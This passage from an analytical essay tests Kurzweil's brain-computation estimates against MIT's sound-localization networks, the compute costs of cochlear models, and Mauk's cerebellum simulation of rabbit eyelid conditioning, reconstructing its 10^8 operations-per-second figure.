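This figure is 200 times Kurzweil's estimate. If the neuron count covered only one side of the baby's colliculus, doubling it would lower the figure to about 10^16.

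The cost of the model is just as uncertain, so it makes sense to vary both:

| Cost of the model | 10^8 neurons (Kurzweil's share) | 10^7 neurons (cortex, from the slides) | 5 × 10^5 neurons (brainstem and midbrain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^9 cps (a personal computer) | 10^12 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 10^10 cps (full cross-correlation) | 10^13 | 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 10^11 cps (Watts's estimate) | 10^14 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 |

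Only the top right figure is based on comparing software that Watts had running with the neurons whose work it imitated. It is close to Kurzweil's answer by coincidence, because a 100-fold reduction in the model's compute nearly cancels out a 200-fold reduction in the number of neurons. The figure also assumes that the software did everything these regions do, and did it equally well, which nobody has shown.

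I would not replace Kurzweil's 10^14 with 2 × 10^16 either. That estimate implies 2 × 10^5 cps for every neuron in the brain, compared with 10^3 in Kurzweil's version. The neurons that compare arrival times do unusually fast and precise work, while most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells with only a few synapses each. There's no good reason to think all neurons need the same amount of computation, and an estimate scaled up from a smaller region depends more on this assumption.

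Kurzweil's "at least" 0.1 percent, by contrast, means that 10^14 could be too high, since a share of 0.5 percent would give only 2 × 10^13. He called 10^14 a ballpark estimate, as if it were in the middle of the range. By his wording it is an upper limit, but only if Watts's 10^11 is right and the auditory cortex is the right region to count.

Kurzweil's best defence is that he never claimed much precision. He said he wouldn't want to rely on any single calculation, and he rounded to the nearest power of ten, which allows for an error of about a factor of three in either direction. That margin does not cover a factor of 200 from choosing a different part of the auditory pathway, or a factor of almost 100 from choosing a different algorithm.

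Errors of this size matter less for his forecasts. He calculated that a factor of a thousand corresponds to eight years, so by the same reckoning, an estimate 200 times too low would delay the singularity by about six years.

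## What later models needed to match human hearing

To show that a program locates sounds as well as people do, researchers have to give both the same listening tests and publish the results. Josh McDermott's group at MIT has done this for several of its own hearing models.

### Training a network to locate sounds

Each of the group's models simulates the cochlea and the auditory nerve, then passes the result to an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The researchers play natural sounds to the model, compare its answers with the correct ones, and adjust the numbers to reduce the errors. They never train it on people's answers, so if the finished model makes the same mistakes as people, it didn't learn them by copying people.

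The group first used this approach for pitch. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, found that the networks best at estimating pitch also shared many characteristics of human pitch judgments. Francl and McDermott (2022) built a sound localization model and trained it on noisy one-second scenes from five simulated rooms. Like people, the trained model relied on the interaural time difference (ITD) for low-frequency sounds and the interaural level difference (ILD) for high-frequency ones. It estimated a sound's elevation from how the outer ear filters it.

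*Models optimized for real-world tasks* (2024) kept the task and the ten best network designs from the 2022 study, but made the simulated ear and the training more realistic. Saddler and McDermott simulated 32,000 nerve fibres per ear and trained the networks on 1.8 million scenes from 1,800 virtual rooms. In each scene, a natural sound came from one direction while background noise came from several others. The network had to choose the natural sound's direction from 504 options, spaced 5 degrees apart horizontally and 10 degrees vertically.

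Eleven people with normal hearing then took a localization test in front of 95 loudspeakers. On each trial, one loudspeaker played a natural sound, nine others played noise, and the listener reported where the sound had come from. The researchers ran the model on the same 460 sounds in a virtual copy of the room, using every combination of sound, loudspeaker and noise level. The model located sounds in noise almost as well as people did, except when the noise was loudest. Saddler and McDermott suspect that it sometimes located the noise instead of the sound.

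They also simulated eight earlier experiments. In one, 13 people had listened over headphones to sounds with an extra ITD or ILD, and the experimenters had measured how far the apparent direction shifted. The model's answers shifted in much the same way. The human data for some of the other experiments come from fewer people, with one listener for the smallest detectable angle and four for the smallest detectable change in ITD.

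Still, anyone can check which tests the model passed, how many people took them, and how they scored, which is not possible for Watts's model.

### What failed when timing was less precise

Auditory nerve fibres tend to fire at the same point in each cycle of a sound wave, which researchers call phase locking. In non-human mammals, it occurs up to about 3,000 to 5,000 Hz. Saddler and McDermott set the limit at 3,000 Hz in their standard model and trained other versions with limits of 1,000, 320 and 50 Hz. The lower limits made spike timing less precise but hardly changed how many spikes each fibre produced.

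Lowering the limit to 1,000 Hz did not make localization worse. With a limit of 50 Hz, the average error was 6.4 degrees larger than with a limit of 3,000 Hz. The versions with limits of 320 and 50 Hz gradually lost sensitivity to ITD and became more sensitive than people are to the ILD of low-frequency sounds. They also depended on the outer ear's filtering to judge horizontal direction, which people hardly do.

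All the versions, even the one at 50 Hz, showed the precedence effect, as people do: the first moments of a sound determine where it seems to come from, so echoes have little influence. A model can therefore reproduce this effect without the timing information that people use, and one with badly degraded input would pass if this were the only test.

The standard model failed to match human hearing on one test because it was too sensitive. People can't detect the ITD of a pure tone above about 1,500 Hz, but the model could detect changes of around 20 microseconds even at 2,500 Hz. In the brain, signals from each ear pass through several synapses before they meet, and they lose some precision at each one. The networks could compare signals from the two ears in their first layer. When Saddler and McDermott made the early layers process each ear separately, the superhuman sensitivity disappeared,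 and the model located natural sounds in noise just as well as before.

They also trained networks to recognize speech. Given a two-second clip with background noise, a network had to identify the word in the middle, out of 794, and the speaker, out of 433. The researchers compared the model with people in 43 kinds of noise, in which people scored from 25 to 80 percent correct. The model's scores accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in people's scores that any model could explain. Timing mattered much less for words than for voices. Lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz reduced accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for words and 10.5 for voices.

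### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied the same approach to other kinds of hearing. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) trained networks to recognize everyday sounds, including several at once. The networks were nearly as accurate as people and succeeded and failed in a similar pattern in many conditions, though the paper describes the match as qualitative. Networks trained on more data resembled people more closely.

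Two projects from 2025 extended the work on localization. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes a network that gives a probability for every possible direction instead of a single answer, so its confidence can be compared with people's. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* replaces the normal nerve signals with those an implant would produce. It also notes that networks of this type still differ from people in some significant ways.

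Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, found such differences in speech recognizers built by engineers. They cut recordings into short segments and distorted each one. Reversing the segments or speeding up the speech affected the recognizers much as it affected people. But under some conditions, people could understand the speech again and none of the recognizers could. A network that agrees with people on several classic experiments may therefore still differ from them on another.

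### How much computation the networks need

The MIT papers don't report FLOP/s, but Saddler and McDermott list the size of every layer, which is enough to calculate it. The networks are convolutional: each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and at every position each filter multiplies the numbers it covers by its own weights and adds up the results. The number of multiplications in a layer is

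positions × inputs per filter × number of filters

The input for one second of sound has 50 frequency channels and 10,000 time steps, so the first layer has 500,000 positions. Each position has six numbers, one for each of three types of nerve fibre in each ear. A filter that covers two channels and four time steps therefore has 2 × 4 × 6, or 48, inputs. Between layers, the network shrinks the data by keeping only the largest value in each small group.

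These are the numbers for the smallest of the ten localization networks, assuming that the filters themselves don't shrink the data:

| Layer | Positions | Inputs per filter | Filters | Multiplications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500,000 | 48 | 32 | 7.7 × 10^8 |
| 2 | 125,000 | 256 | 32 | 1.0 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 31,250 | 1,536 | 64 | 3.1 × 10^9 |
| 4 | 15,625 | 128 | 128 | 2.6 × 10^8 |
| 5 | 1 | about 1,000,000 | 512 | 5.1 × 10^8 |

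The network performs a total of 5.6 × 10^9 multiplications for each second of sound. The final step, which chooses a direction, adds almost nothing to this total. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so running the network in real time takes about 1.1 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

The same calculation gives between 5 × 10^10 and 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s for the other nine, and the average of all ten is about 1.1 × 10^11. A typical network for words and voices needs about 6 × 10^10. These figures are for running a trained network and don't include the compute used to train it.

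### CARFAC, a cheap simulated ear

The simulated ear adds to the cost, by an amount that depends enormously on how the programmer builds it.

CARFAC (cascade of asymmetric resonators with fast-acting compression) is one of the options that require the least compute. It is the modern version of Richard Lyon's chain of filters, on which Watts based his cochlea model. It controls gain by adjusting how strongly each filter resonates. According to *Autoencoding sensory substitution* (2019), CARFAC reproduces human cochlear mechanics exceptionally well compared with other hearing models.

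Lyon, Schonberger and colleagues (2024), in *The CARFAC v2 Cochlear Model in Matlab, NumPy, and JAX*, describe the second version. Its simulated hair cells follow fast vibrations less closely than before, with about half the phase locking at 3,000 Hz, which may be more accurate for people. The model processes 22,050 samples per second by default. Engineers are still finding uses for it, and *Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* (2026) uses a version with 64 filters. Allowing a generous 100 operations per filter for each sample, two ears would need

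2 ears × 64 filters × 22,050 samples × 100 operations ≈ 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s

This is less than 1 percent of what an average localization network needs.

### Detailed ears and their fast copies

For their main results, Saddler and McDermott used a much more detailed model of the ear, which simulates the synapses between hair cells and nerve fibres and runs at 100,000 time steps per second. It was too slow to run during training, so they calculated its output in advance. That output took up 12 terabytes for each version of the localization data.

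They then repeated the experiments with a simple bank of filters in place of the detailed ear, and the results were mostly the same. (One exception was the pure-tone ITD test, in which the model did poorly overall.) This simpler ear has 50 channels and takes 50,000 samples per second. Each filter combines the last 50 milliseconds of sound, or 2,500 samples. Calculated directly, the filtering takes

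2 ears × 50 channels × 50,000 samples × 2,500 multiplications × 2 ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s

where the last 2 is for the additions. A second filter of the same length limits the phase locking and brings the total to 5 × 10^10. That is over 100 times as much as CARFAC, mainly because CARFAC's filters reuse their previous outputs instead of going back over 2,500 samples each time.

Another way to avoid a slow model is to train a neural network to imitate it. In *A convolutional neural-network model of human cochlear mechanics and filter tuning*, Baby, Van Den Broucke and Verhulst (2020) trained a network called CoNNear to imitate a transmission-line model, which divides the basilar membrane into sections and solves equations for the motion of each one. Each section's response depends on the sections before it, so a computer can't calculate them all at once. CoNNear instead uses eight convolutional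 layers, which a graphics processor can run largely in parallel.

Baby and colleagues trained CoNNear on recorded speech to reproduce the vibrations that the transmission-line model calculated at 201 places along the membrane. The training data included no measurements from real ears. The researchers scored CoNNear by the average difference between the two models' outputs. For pure tones up to 4,000 Hz and quieter than 80 decibels, this average difference was less than 5 percent of the transmission-line model's peak response.

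That 5 percent is CoNNear's error in copying a transmission-line model, and it excludes that model's own error in describing the ear. *Machines hear better when they have ears* (2018) explains that researchers can calibrate a transmission-line model with the faint sounds that ears emit, which gives CoNNear an indirect link to human hearing. Baby and colleagues also compared CoNNear's frequency tuning with an estimate for people. But *Including two-dimensional pressure-focusing in transmission-line cochlear models* refers to long-standing shortcomings in how such models predict the cochlea's response, and it demonstrates its correction only in a simplified model.

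Drakopoulos, Baby and Verhulst (2021), in *A convolutional neural-network framework for modelling auditory sensory cells and synapses*, used neural networks to approximate existing models of the hair cells and nerve fibres. The networks ran 70 times faster than the original models on an ordinary processor and 280 times faster on a graphics processor.

A faster program doesn't necessarily do fewer operations. CoNNear's second layer applies 128 filters, each with 64 × 128 inputs, 5,000 times per second. That takes 5.2 × 10^9 multiplications per second, or about 10^10 FLOP/s with the additions. All eight layers need roughly 10^11 FLOP/s per ear. The hair-cell network is smaller, but it has to run separately for each of the 201 places, which takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s per ear.

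| Component | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| CARFAC, two ears | 3 × 10^8 |
| Saddler and McDermott's simple ear, two ears | 5 × 10^10 |
| CoNNear cochlea, two ears | 2 × 10^11 |
| CoNNear hair cells, two ears | 4 × 10^12 |
| Localization network | 1.1 × 10^10 to 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Word and voice network | 6 × 10^10 |

All of these figures are calculated from the published designs, not measured. The CoNNear figures are the roughest because they depend on how the network joins its early layers to its later ones.

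### What these costs mean for the 10^11 figure

Watts's estimate of 10^11 cps for human-level localization seems reasonable compared with the compute these networks need. With the simple ear, a localization model needs between 6 × 10^10 and 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. With an ear that needs as little compute as CARFAC, the range would be about 10^10 to 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s if the networks worked as well with it, which nobody seems to have tested. Dividing the second range by Kurzweil's region share of 0.1 percent gives roughly 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The evidence for how much compute the model needs is therefore much better than it was in 2005, but the networks don't help to decide which neurons to count.

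Adding the word and voice network makes the comparison with the auditory cortex a little fairer, since the cortex does much more than locate sounds. It raises the compute for an average localization network with the simple ear from about 1.6 × 10^11 to 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which would still give about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain. But the added network picks one of 794 words out of a clip, while most people know far more words and can follow a conversation. The localization model also handles only sounds that stay still in simplified rooms. Human hearing as a whole could need considerably more compute.

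It could also need less computation, because the researchers chose their network designs for accuracy rather than efficiency. Using CoNNear's hair cells as the ear would be the most wasteful choice. They alone would raise the whole-brain estimate to 4 × 10^15, and nearly all of that computation would imitate details that made little difference to the model's behaviour. Saddler and McDermott got most of their results with a far simpler ear.

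The networks also don't show how much computation the brainstem does. Saddler and McDermott treat theirs as a "black box", which can show what information hearing depends on but not how neurons extract it. After the simulated nerve, the network has no spikes and nothing that corresponds to the superior olive or the inferior colliculus. The brain may also divide the work quite differently. In *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms*, a small circuit modelled on the lateral superior olive can only distinguish left from right, but its output is enough to train a larger network to locate sounds.

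The ten localization networks were the best performers in a large search, yet the number of operations they need varies by a factor of 15. Even if the brainstem locates sounds exactly as well as they do, the amount of computation it does could fall anywhere in that range or well outside it.

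## What the Texas cerebellum simulation reproduced

Kurzweil based his second estimate on a cell-level simulation that the neuroscientist Michael Mauk and his colleagues wrote at the University of Texas. Mauk's group, unlike Watts, published its tests in scientific journals. Nearly all the tests involve eyelid conditioning, in which an animal learns to close its eye when it hears a tone that has repeatedly preceded a puff of air.

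The simulation went through several versions. Buonomano and Mauk (1994), in *Neural Network Model of the Cerebellum*, modelled the input layers and a single Purkinje cell. Medina and Mauk (1999), in *Simulations of Cerebellar Motor Learning*, examined how the cells that carry the cerebellum's output might store memories. Medina, Garcia and colleagues (2000), in *Timing Mechanisms in the Cerebellum*, used a version with 12,000 granule cells to make predictions about rabbits. Kurzweil's description of a simulation with over 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses best fits the later versions.

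### Why eyelid conditioning is a useful test

In each training trial, a rabbit hears a tone, and a puff of air hits its eye a fixed time after the tone begins. At first the rabbit blinks only in response to the puff. After many trials it starts to close its eye before the puff, and the closure peaks at about the time the puff is due. If the experimenter keeps playing the tone but stops the puffs, the learned blink fades, which psychologists call extinction. When the puffs start again, the rabbit relearns much faster than it learned the first time, an effect called savings.

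Rabbits learn only if the delay between tone and puff falls within a certain range. Buonomano and Mauk put the minimum at 80 to 100 milliseconds and the maximum at 2 to 3 seconds. Hausknecht, Li and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Capabilities of a Simulated Cerebellum*, give a lower maximum of 1.5 seconds.

A simulation of the cerebellum needs realistic inputs and an output that someone can interpret, and for most behaviours neither is available. Eyelid conditioning is an exception. Li, Hausknecht and colleagues (2012), in *Using a million cell simulation of the cerebellum*, summarize what earlier experiments on animals had established:

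- The tone reaches the cerebellum on mossy fibres, which carry information about the body and its surroundings.
- The puff reaches it on climbing fibres, which come from a group of cells in the brainstem called the inferior olive.
- The learned blink depends on output from one of the deep nuclei, the groups of cells beneath the cerebellar cortex that send its results to the rest of the brain.

A programmer can activate the simulated mossy and climbing fibres in the right order, treat the activity of the simulated nucleus as a blink, and compare it with the blinks of real rabbits.

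### The cells and their connections

These are the cells in the 1994 version:

| Cell type | Number | Inputs to each cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mossy fibre | 500 | set by the programmer |
| Granule cell | 10,000 | 3 mossy fibres and 3 Golgi cells |
| Golgi cell | 900 | 100 granule cells and 20 mossy fibres |
| Purkinje cell | 1 | all 10,000 granule cells |

Golgi cells inhibit granule cells, making them less likely to fire. Multiplying the number of cells of each type by the number of inputs per cell gives 60,000 synapses onto granule cells, 108,000 onto Golgi cells and 10,000 onto the Purkinje cell. The total of 178,000 is well below Kurzweil's 300,000, which is one reason to think he was describing a later version of the simulation.

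Even a model of this size can't keep all the proportions of a real cerebellum. A real cerebellum has about 5,000 granule cells for every Golgi cell, so a model with 10,000 granule cells should have only two Golgi cells. But each real granule cell contacts 5 to 10 Golgi cells, which is impossible with only two. Buonomano and Mauk decided that the number of connections per cell mattered more, so they used one Golgi cell for every 11 granule cells.

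The later versions added the rest of the circuit, including basket and stellate cells (which inhibit Purkinje cells), the deep nucleus and the inferior olive. They also had more than one Purkinje cell. Li and colleagues report that each Purkinje cell in the 12,000-cell version had about 1/160 as many granule-cell inputs as a real one. They put the real number at 80,000 in one place, and their other ratios imply nearly 100,000, so each simulated Purkinje cell had about 500 to 600 inputs. If each granule cell contacted only one Purkinje cell, as in the group's later million-cell version, there were 20 to 24 Purkinje cells.

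### What happens during a trial

In the 1994 version, 5 percent of the mossy fibres are active as background before the tone. When the tone begins, another 20 percent start firing at a steady 100 times per second. This signal indicates that the tone is on but not how long it has been on, so the circuit has to produce any timing itself.

The mossy fibres excite some of the granule cells, which excite some of the Golgi cells. The Golgi cells inhibit a partly different set of granule cells. This changes which granule cells are active, and so which Golgi cells are, and the cycle continues for as long as the tone lasts. The number of active granule cells stays roughly constant, but the set active 200 milliseconds after the tone starts has little in common with the set active at 100 or 300 milliseconds, so it can identify that moment.

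Suppose the puff arrives at 200 milliseconds. A climbing fibre signals it to the Purkinje cell, and the synapses from the granule cells active at that moment weaken. On the next trial, if the same granule cells fire at 200 milliseconds, they excite the Purkinje cell less, and its activity dips.

Purkinje cells inhibit the deep nucleus. When they fire less, the nucleus can respond to the mossy fibres, which also excite it directly, and its output closes the eye. The timing of the blink therefore depends on when the Purkinje cells pause.

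The pause begins a little before 200 milliseconds because many of the granule cells active at 200 milliseconds are also active shortly before and after. This gives the simulation the same kind of anticipation that rabbits show, although Buonomano and Mauk did not add a separate mechanism to produce it.

### The equation for each cell

The granule and Golgi cells are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In its standard form, the equation for a granule cell is

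C × dV/dt = g_leak × (E_leak − V) + g_exc × (E_exc − V) + g_inh × (E_inh − V)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how quickly V can change. Each term on the right pulls V towards a particular voltage with a strength g, called a conductance. In the 1994 version, the leak pulls V towards −60 millivolts, excitation from the mossy fibres towards 0, and inhibition from the Golgi cells towards −80. The cell fires when V reaches −40. Its threshold then jumps to −35 and gradually returns to −40, making it harder for the cell to fire again immediately.

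Each synaptic conductance follows a second equation:

dg/dt = W × S × (1 − g) − g/τ

S represents incoming spikes, W is the strength of the synapse, and τ determines how quickly a spike's effect wears off. The factor (1 − g) keeps the conductance from exceeding 1.

The constants that Buonomano and Mauk list show how strongly a Golgi cell can influence a granule cell. The leak conductance is 0.07. To hold the voltage at −40 without any inhibition, the excitatory conductance has to be 0.035, since 0.07 × 20 = 0.035 × 40. A spike from one mossy fibre adds 0.15, which is more than enough. But a spike from one Golgi cell adds an inhibitory conductance of 0.15, and this raises the excitation required to 0.185. A single mossy-fibre spike no longer suffices. (Both effects fade quickly, so whether the cell actually fires also depends on the order and timing of the spikes.)

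The longest time constant for these synapses is 5, presumably in milliseconds. No single cell or synapse in the model could time a delay of several hundred milliseconds. Other models from that period timed such delays using cells that responded at different speeds or oscillated at different frequencies. Buonomano and Mauk left these out to show that the loop between granule and Golgi cells could be enough.

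### The two learning rules

In the 1994 version, learning took a single trial. The program zeroed the strength of every granule-to-Purkinje synapse whose granule cell had fired at least three times between 200 and 205 milliseconds. Later versions changed synaptic strengths gradually, at two places in the circuit.

The first rule applies to synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells. In simplified form, the change in strength each time the granule cell fires is

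- −a if a climbing-fibre spike follows shortly afterwards
- +b if it does not

where a and b are small positive numbers. Climbing fibres fire occasionally even without a puff, so both changes go on all the time. If p is the proportion of a granule cell's spikes that a climbing-fibre spike follows, its synapse is stable when

p × a = (1 − p) × b

For example, if a is nine times b, the synapse keeps its strength when p is 0.1. During training, granule cells that are active just before the puff have a p above 0.1, so their synapses weaken.

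Extinction reverses the learning. The deep nucleus inhibits the inferior olive, so each learned blink also suppresses the climbing fibres. If no puff arrives to activate them, p falls below 0.1 and the synapses regain their strength. Li and colleagues attribute extinction to this loss of climbing-fibre activity, and cite a 2002 paper in which Medina, Nores and Mauk concluded that inhibition of climbing fibres is a signal for extinction in animals too.

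The second rule applies to synapses from mossy fibres to the deep nucleus. When a mossy fibre fires, the strength of its synapse changes by

- +c if the Purkinje cells are unusually quiet
- −d if they are very active

with c and d again small and positive. The second kind of learning therefore depends on the first. Once the Purkinje cells have learned to pause during the tone, the mossy fibres that carry the tone become better at exciting the nucleus.

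Medina and Mauk chose this rule after comparing it with two alternatives, in which the activity of the climbing fibres or of the nucleus controlled the change. With either alternative, ordinary background activity made synaptic strengths drift, and the simulation lost what it had learned. Only the rule controlled by Purkinje cells preserved the memory. If the rest of the simulated circuit is accurate, this is a good argument that real synapses don't follow the other two rules, but it is not a measurement of how real synapses change. Li and colleagues cite later experiments on these synapses and write only that Purkinje cells "appear to control" them.

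### Learning and timing compared with rabbits

Buonomano and Mauk showed that the 1994 network could store two delays at once. They simulated two tones, using a different set of mossy fibres for each, and trained the network with a puff 150 milliseconds after the start of one tone and 350 milliseconds after the start of the other. After training, the Purkinje cell's activity dipped at the right time for each tone.

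The 12,000-cell version learned over many trials, as animals do. Li and colleagues compared its performance with what rabbits do at different delays:

| Delay from tone to puff | Rabbits | 12,000-cell simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 milliseconds | do not learn | did not learn |
| 250 milliseconds | learn | learned well |
| 750 milliseconds | learn | learned well, with a later response |
| 1,000 milliseconds | learn | responded poorly and unreliably |
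| 1,150 milliseconds | learn | learned almost nothing |

The simulation's success at 250 and 750 milliseconds is more impressive because its mechanism contains no clock. Its failure to learn at 100 milliseconds also counts in its favour, since an ordinary program for associating two signals would easily learn with such a short delay.

But the comparison is mostly qualitative. Li and colleagues show a hundred simulated responses at each delay and describe them as robust, poor or absent. They don't report how much the timing of the simulated blinks differed from that of real ones. This is weaker evidence than the MIT tests of sound localization, which compared the size of the model's errors with people's.

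### Damaging the simulated cortex

Mauk's group also used the simulation to predict the results of experiments on rabbits. Programmers can fit a simulation to findings they already have, so predictions about new experiments are a better test of the model.

Researchers already knew that damage to the cerebellar cortex in a trained rabbit disrupts the timing of the learned blink without abolishing it. The simulated circuit suggests that the blink survives because training has made the mossy fibres better at exciting the nucleus. Without Purkinje cells to inhibit it until the right moment, the nucleus should respond as soon as the tone begins.

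Medina and colleagues also used their simulation to predict the effect of losing only part of the cortex. The simulated responses were correctly timed because different granule cells were active at different times, and because training strengthened the response when the puff was due and suppressed it at other times during the tone. Partial damage weakens the suppression without removing all of the learned timing, so the simulation predicted an unusual pattern of responses. The group then made small lesions in the cortex of trained rabbits and found the predicted pattern.

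A second prediction was about savings, the faster relearning of a response after extinction. Medina's 2000 dissertation, *Cerebellar mechanisms for motor learning*, explains that extinction in the simulation restores the synapses onto the Purkinje cells but leaves some of the change in the nucleus. Relearning is faster because only the cortex has to learn again. Medina tested this in animals by temporarily disconnecting the cerebellar cortex at various stages of extinction and relearning. Any response that the tone still produced with the cortex disconnected had to come from changes elsewhere.

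Medina wrote that the results confirmed the prediction. *A Mechanism for Savings in the Cerebellum* (Medina, Garcia and Mauk, 2001) concluded more cautiously that some of the memory survives extinction outside the cerebellar cortex, "possibly in the cerebellar nucleus". Disconnecting the cortex can show that the surviving memory is stored elsewhere, but it can't identify the type of synapse that stores it.

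These two results are the strongest evidence for the simulation. Nobody could have tuned it to match them, because the data did not yet exist. But the evidence is narrow, because both results concern the same learned blink, and the laboratory that built the simulation also ran the experiments.

### Sensitivity to noise and other failures

Buonomano and Mauk called sensitivity to noise the major weakness of the 1994 version. In their main demonstrations, the sequence of active granule cells repeated perfectly because every trial used identical mossy-fibre input and started from exactly the same network state, which a real brain never does.

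To see what a small disturbance would do, they changed the activity of five of the 10,000 granule cells, 150 milliseconds after the tone began. They then measured the overlap with an undisturbed trial:

overlap = 1 − (number of mismatched cells ÷ number of active cells)

The overlap was 100 percent before the disturbance, but about 100 milliseconds later it had dropped to between 10 and 15 percent, the level expected by chance. The loop that changes the set of active cells over time also amplifies any error. If the puff had come at 175 milliseconds in training, the Purkinje cell still showed a weakened response, but if it had come at 250 milliseconds, the response was no longer timed.

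Making the mossy fibres excite the Golgi cells more strongly made the network more resistant to noise in the granule cells. But it also made the Golgi cells follow the steady input from the mossy fibres, so the set of active granule cells changed less and the timing got worse. Buonomano and Mauk chose settings that favoured timing. They suggested that the real cerebellum might balance timing against noise resistance. They also thought that more realistic input, training over many trials, or the correct ratio of Golgi to granule cells might help.

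The sensitivity to noise could explain why rabbits can't learn delays beyond a certain length. If small differences between trials grow during the tone, the set of active granule cells becomes less consistent the longer the tone lasts, until there is no reliable pattern to learn. But the 12,000-cell simulation reached its limit at around 1 second, a delay rabbits can still learn. Having too few granule cells is probably only part of the reason for this lower limit, since the million-cell version did better at 1,000 milliseconds but still learned nothing at 1,150.

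Li and colleagues summed up the 12,000-cell version by saying that it replicates "many (but not all)" of the behavioural properties of eyelid conditioning.

### Other circuits that produce the same blink

Later models have produced correctly timed blinks in other ways, so correct timing doesn't prove that the simulated circuit keeps time the way the brain does.

*A spiking network model for passage-of-time representation in the cerebellum* describes the most similar model, which also relies on granule and Golgi cells. The researchers randomly removed 80 percent of the Golgi cells and ran the conditioning again. The response came too late after training with a delay of 250 milliseconds and too early after training with 750 milliseconds. Nearly the same granule cells were active throughout the tone, so their activity no longer distinguished one moment from another. These results are only loosely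 comparable to those in animals. Mice that lose their Golgi cells have severe movement problems at first but tend to recover gradually.

*Synaptic basis of a sub-second representation of time* describes a model in which timing comes instead from the synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells, which become temporarily stronger or weaker with use, at different rates. The activity of most granule cells peaks within 50 milliseconds of the start of the tone and then declines, quickly in some cells and over as long as 700 milliseconds in others. The Purkinje cells can learn to pause at a particular time by combining these different rates of decline, so the model does not need a loop through the Golgi cells to generate a constantly changing pattern.

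Mauk's group has also revised its explanation. *Timing in the cerebellum*, a University of Texas dissertation, found that inhibition among Golgi cells could help a simulation keep time, especially when one Golgi cell inhibits another that doesn't inhibit it back. The 1994 version had no connections between Golgi cells. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, a recent overview, lists Golgi inhibition, differences between synapses and another cell type, the unipolar brush cell, as possible contributors to timing. The real cerebellum may well use several of these together.

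Where learning takes place is similarly uncertain. In the simulations of *Mesoscale simulations predict the role of synergistic cerebellar plasticity*, the synapses of the cells that inhibit Purkinje cells also change during training, which partly compensates for damage elsewhere. Mauk's simulation includes such cells, but its two learning rules don't apply to their synapses.

A simulation can produce the right behaviour even when the activity inside its circuit is wrong. *Feedback inhibition underlies new computational functions of cerebellar interneurons* trained a later version of the Texas simulation to produce blinks at a variety of delays. The activity of the simulated basket and stellate cells did not correlate with the blinks. The researchers had found in slices of brain tissue that Purkinje cells inhibit some of these cells, so they added this missing connection to bring the simulated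 circuit closer to the real one.

### What the programmers supplied

The simulation covers only what happens between the mossy fibres and the deep nucleus. The programmers had to provide the rest, and they chose many of the details inside the circuit as well:

- They decided which mossy fibres the tone would activate and how fast each would fire. The 1994 version used a constant rate. In the tests that Li and colleagues ran on the larger version, 50 of the 1,024 mossy fibres imitated published recordings of responses to sound. No simulated ear or brainstem turned a sound into those spikes.
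- They delivered the puff as a small electrical push to the inferior olive, at the right time and to the right cells.
- They adjusted the simulation's settings until its behaviour matched data from animals. Hausknecht and colleagues say that they used eyelid conditioning both to tune it and to evaluate it.
- They defined the blink. In the 1994 version it was a dip in the activity of one Purkinje cell. Li and colleagues added up the output of eight nucleus cells over 5 milliseconds, without modelling the muscles of the eyelid or the nerves that control them.
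- They gave each Purkinje cell only a few hundred inputs instead of tens of thousands.

The tuning makes the ordinary results on learning and timing less impressive. McDermott's group did not train its hearing models on people's answers, but Mauk's group used animal behaviour to set up the simulation, so part of the resemblance was built in. This is less of a problem for the lesion experiments, because their results came after the predictions.

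The small number of inputs affects how Purkinje cells learn. A cell with 80,000 inputs can average out random variation in individual granule cells much better than one with 500. If the variation is independent between granule cells, the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 13 times smaller with 80,000. Noise that many granule cells share would not average out, and much of the noise could be shared in a network where disturbing five cells soon changes nearly all of them.

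Animals also need the cerebellum to keep their eyes steady when the head moves, to follow a moving object smoothly and to coordinate several muscles at once. According to Li and colleagues, the group had tested its earlier simulations only against eyelid conditioning. So when Kurzweil wrote in 2005, the published evidence for the Texas simulation covered one muscle action in response to one signal.

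## What the cerebellar figure counts, and what larger simulations cost

Kurzweil based his cerebellar estimate on the 10^8 cps that he said the Texas simulation required. He gave no source for this figure, and the passage in chapter 3 has no endnote for the simulation. His notes to the fuller description in chapter 4 cite papers by Mauk's group but don't give a computing speed. They list the simulation's cells as 10,000 granule cells, 900 Golgi cells, 500 mossy fibres, 20 Purkinje cells and 6 nucleus cells.

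Kurzweil didn't say whether the figure is the speed of the computer that ran the program or the number of operations the program performed. A simple count of the operations does come to 10^8.

### Reconstructing the 10^8

The simulation recalculates the state of every cell at fixed intervals. Li and colleagues used steps of one millisecond in the later million-cell version, which has the same kind of cells. If the older version also took 1,000 steps per simulated second, and each update took about 10 operations, the total is

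10^4 neurons × 1,000 steps × 10 operations = 10^8 operations per second

Ten operations are just enough for a granule cell's voltage equation. The program does three subtractions to find how far the voltage is from the leak, excitatory and inhibitory levels, and three multiplications to weight the differences by their conductances. It then adds up the results (two operations), scales the sum to the time step (one) and adds it to the old voltage (one).

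A working program needs more operations than this. Each granule cell in the 1994 version has six synapses, and updating the conductance of each takes about six operations. Updating the changing threshold adds perhaps four more. That raises the count per step from 10 to 50, or 5 × 10^8 operations per second for the granule cells. Updating the Golgi cells' 108,000 synapses in the same way would take the total past 10^9. A programmer can avoid some of this work, for example by skipping synapses that no spike has reached recently. So 10^8 is a believable figure for the simulation, but at the low end.

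### A cell-level estimate among functional ones

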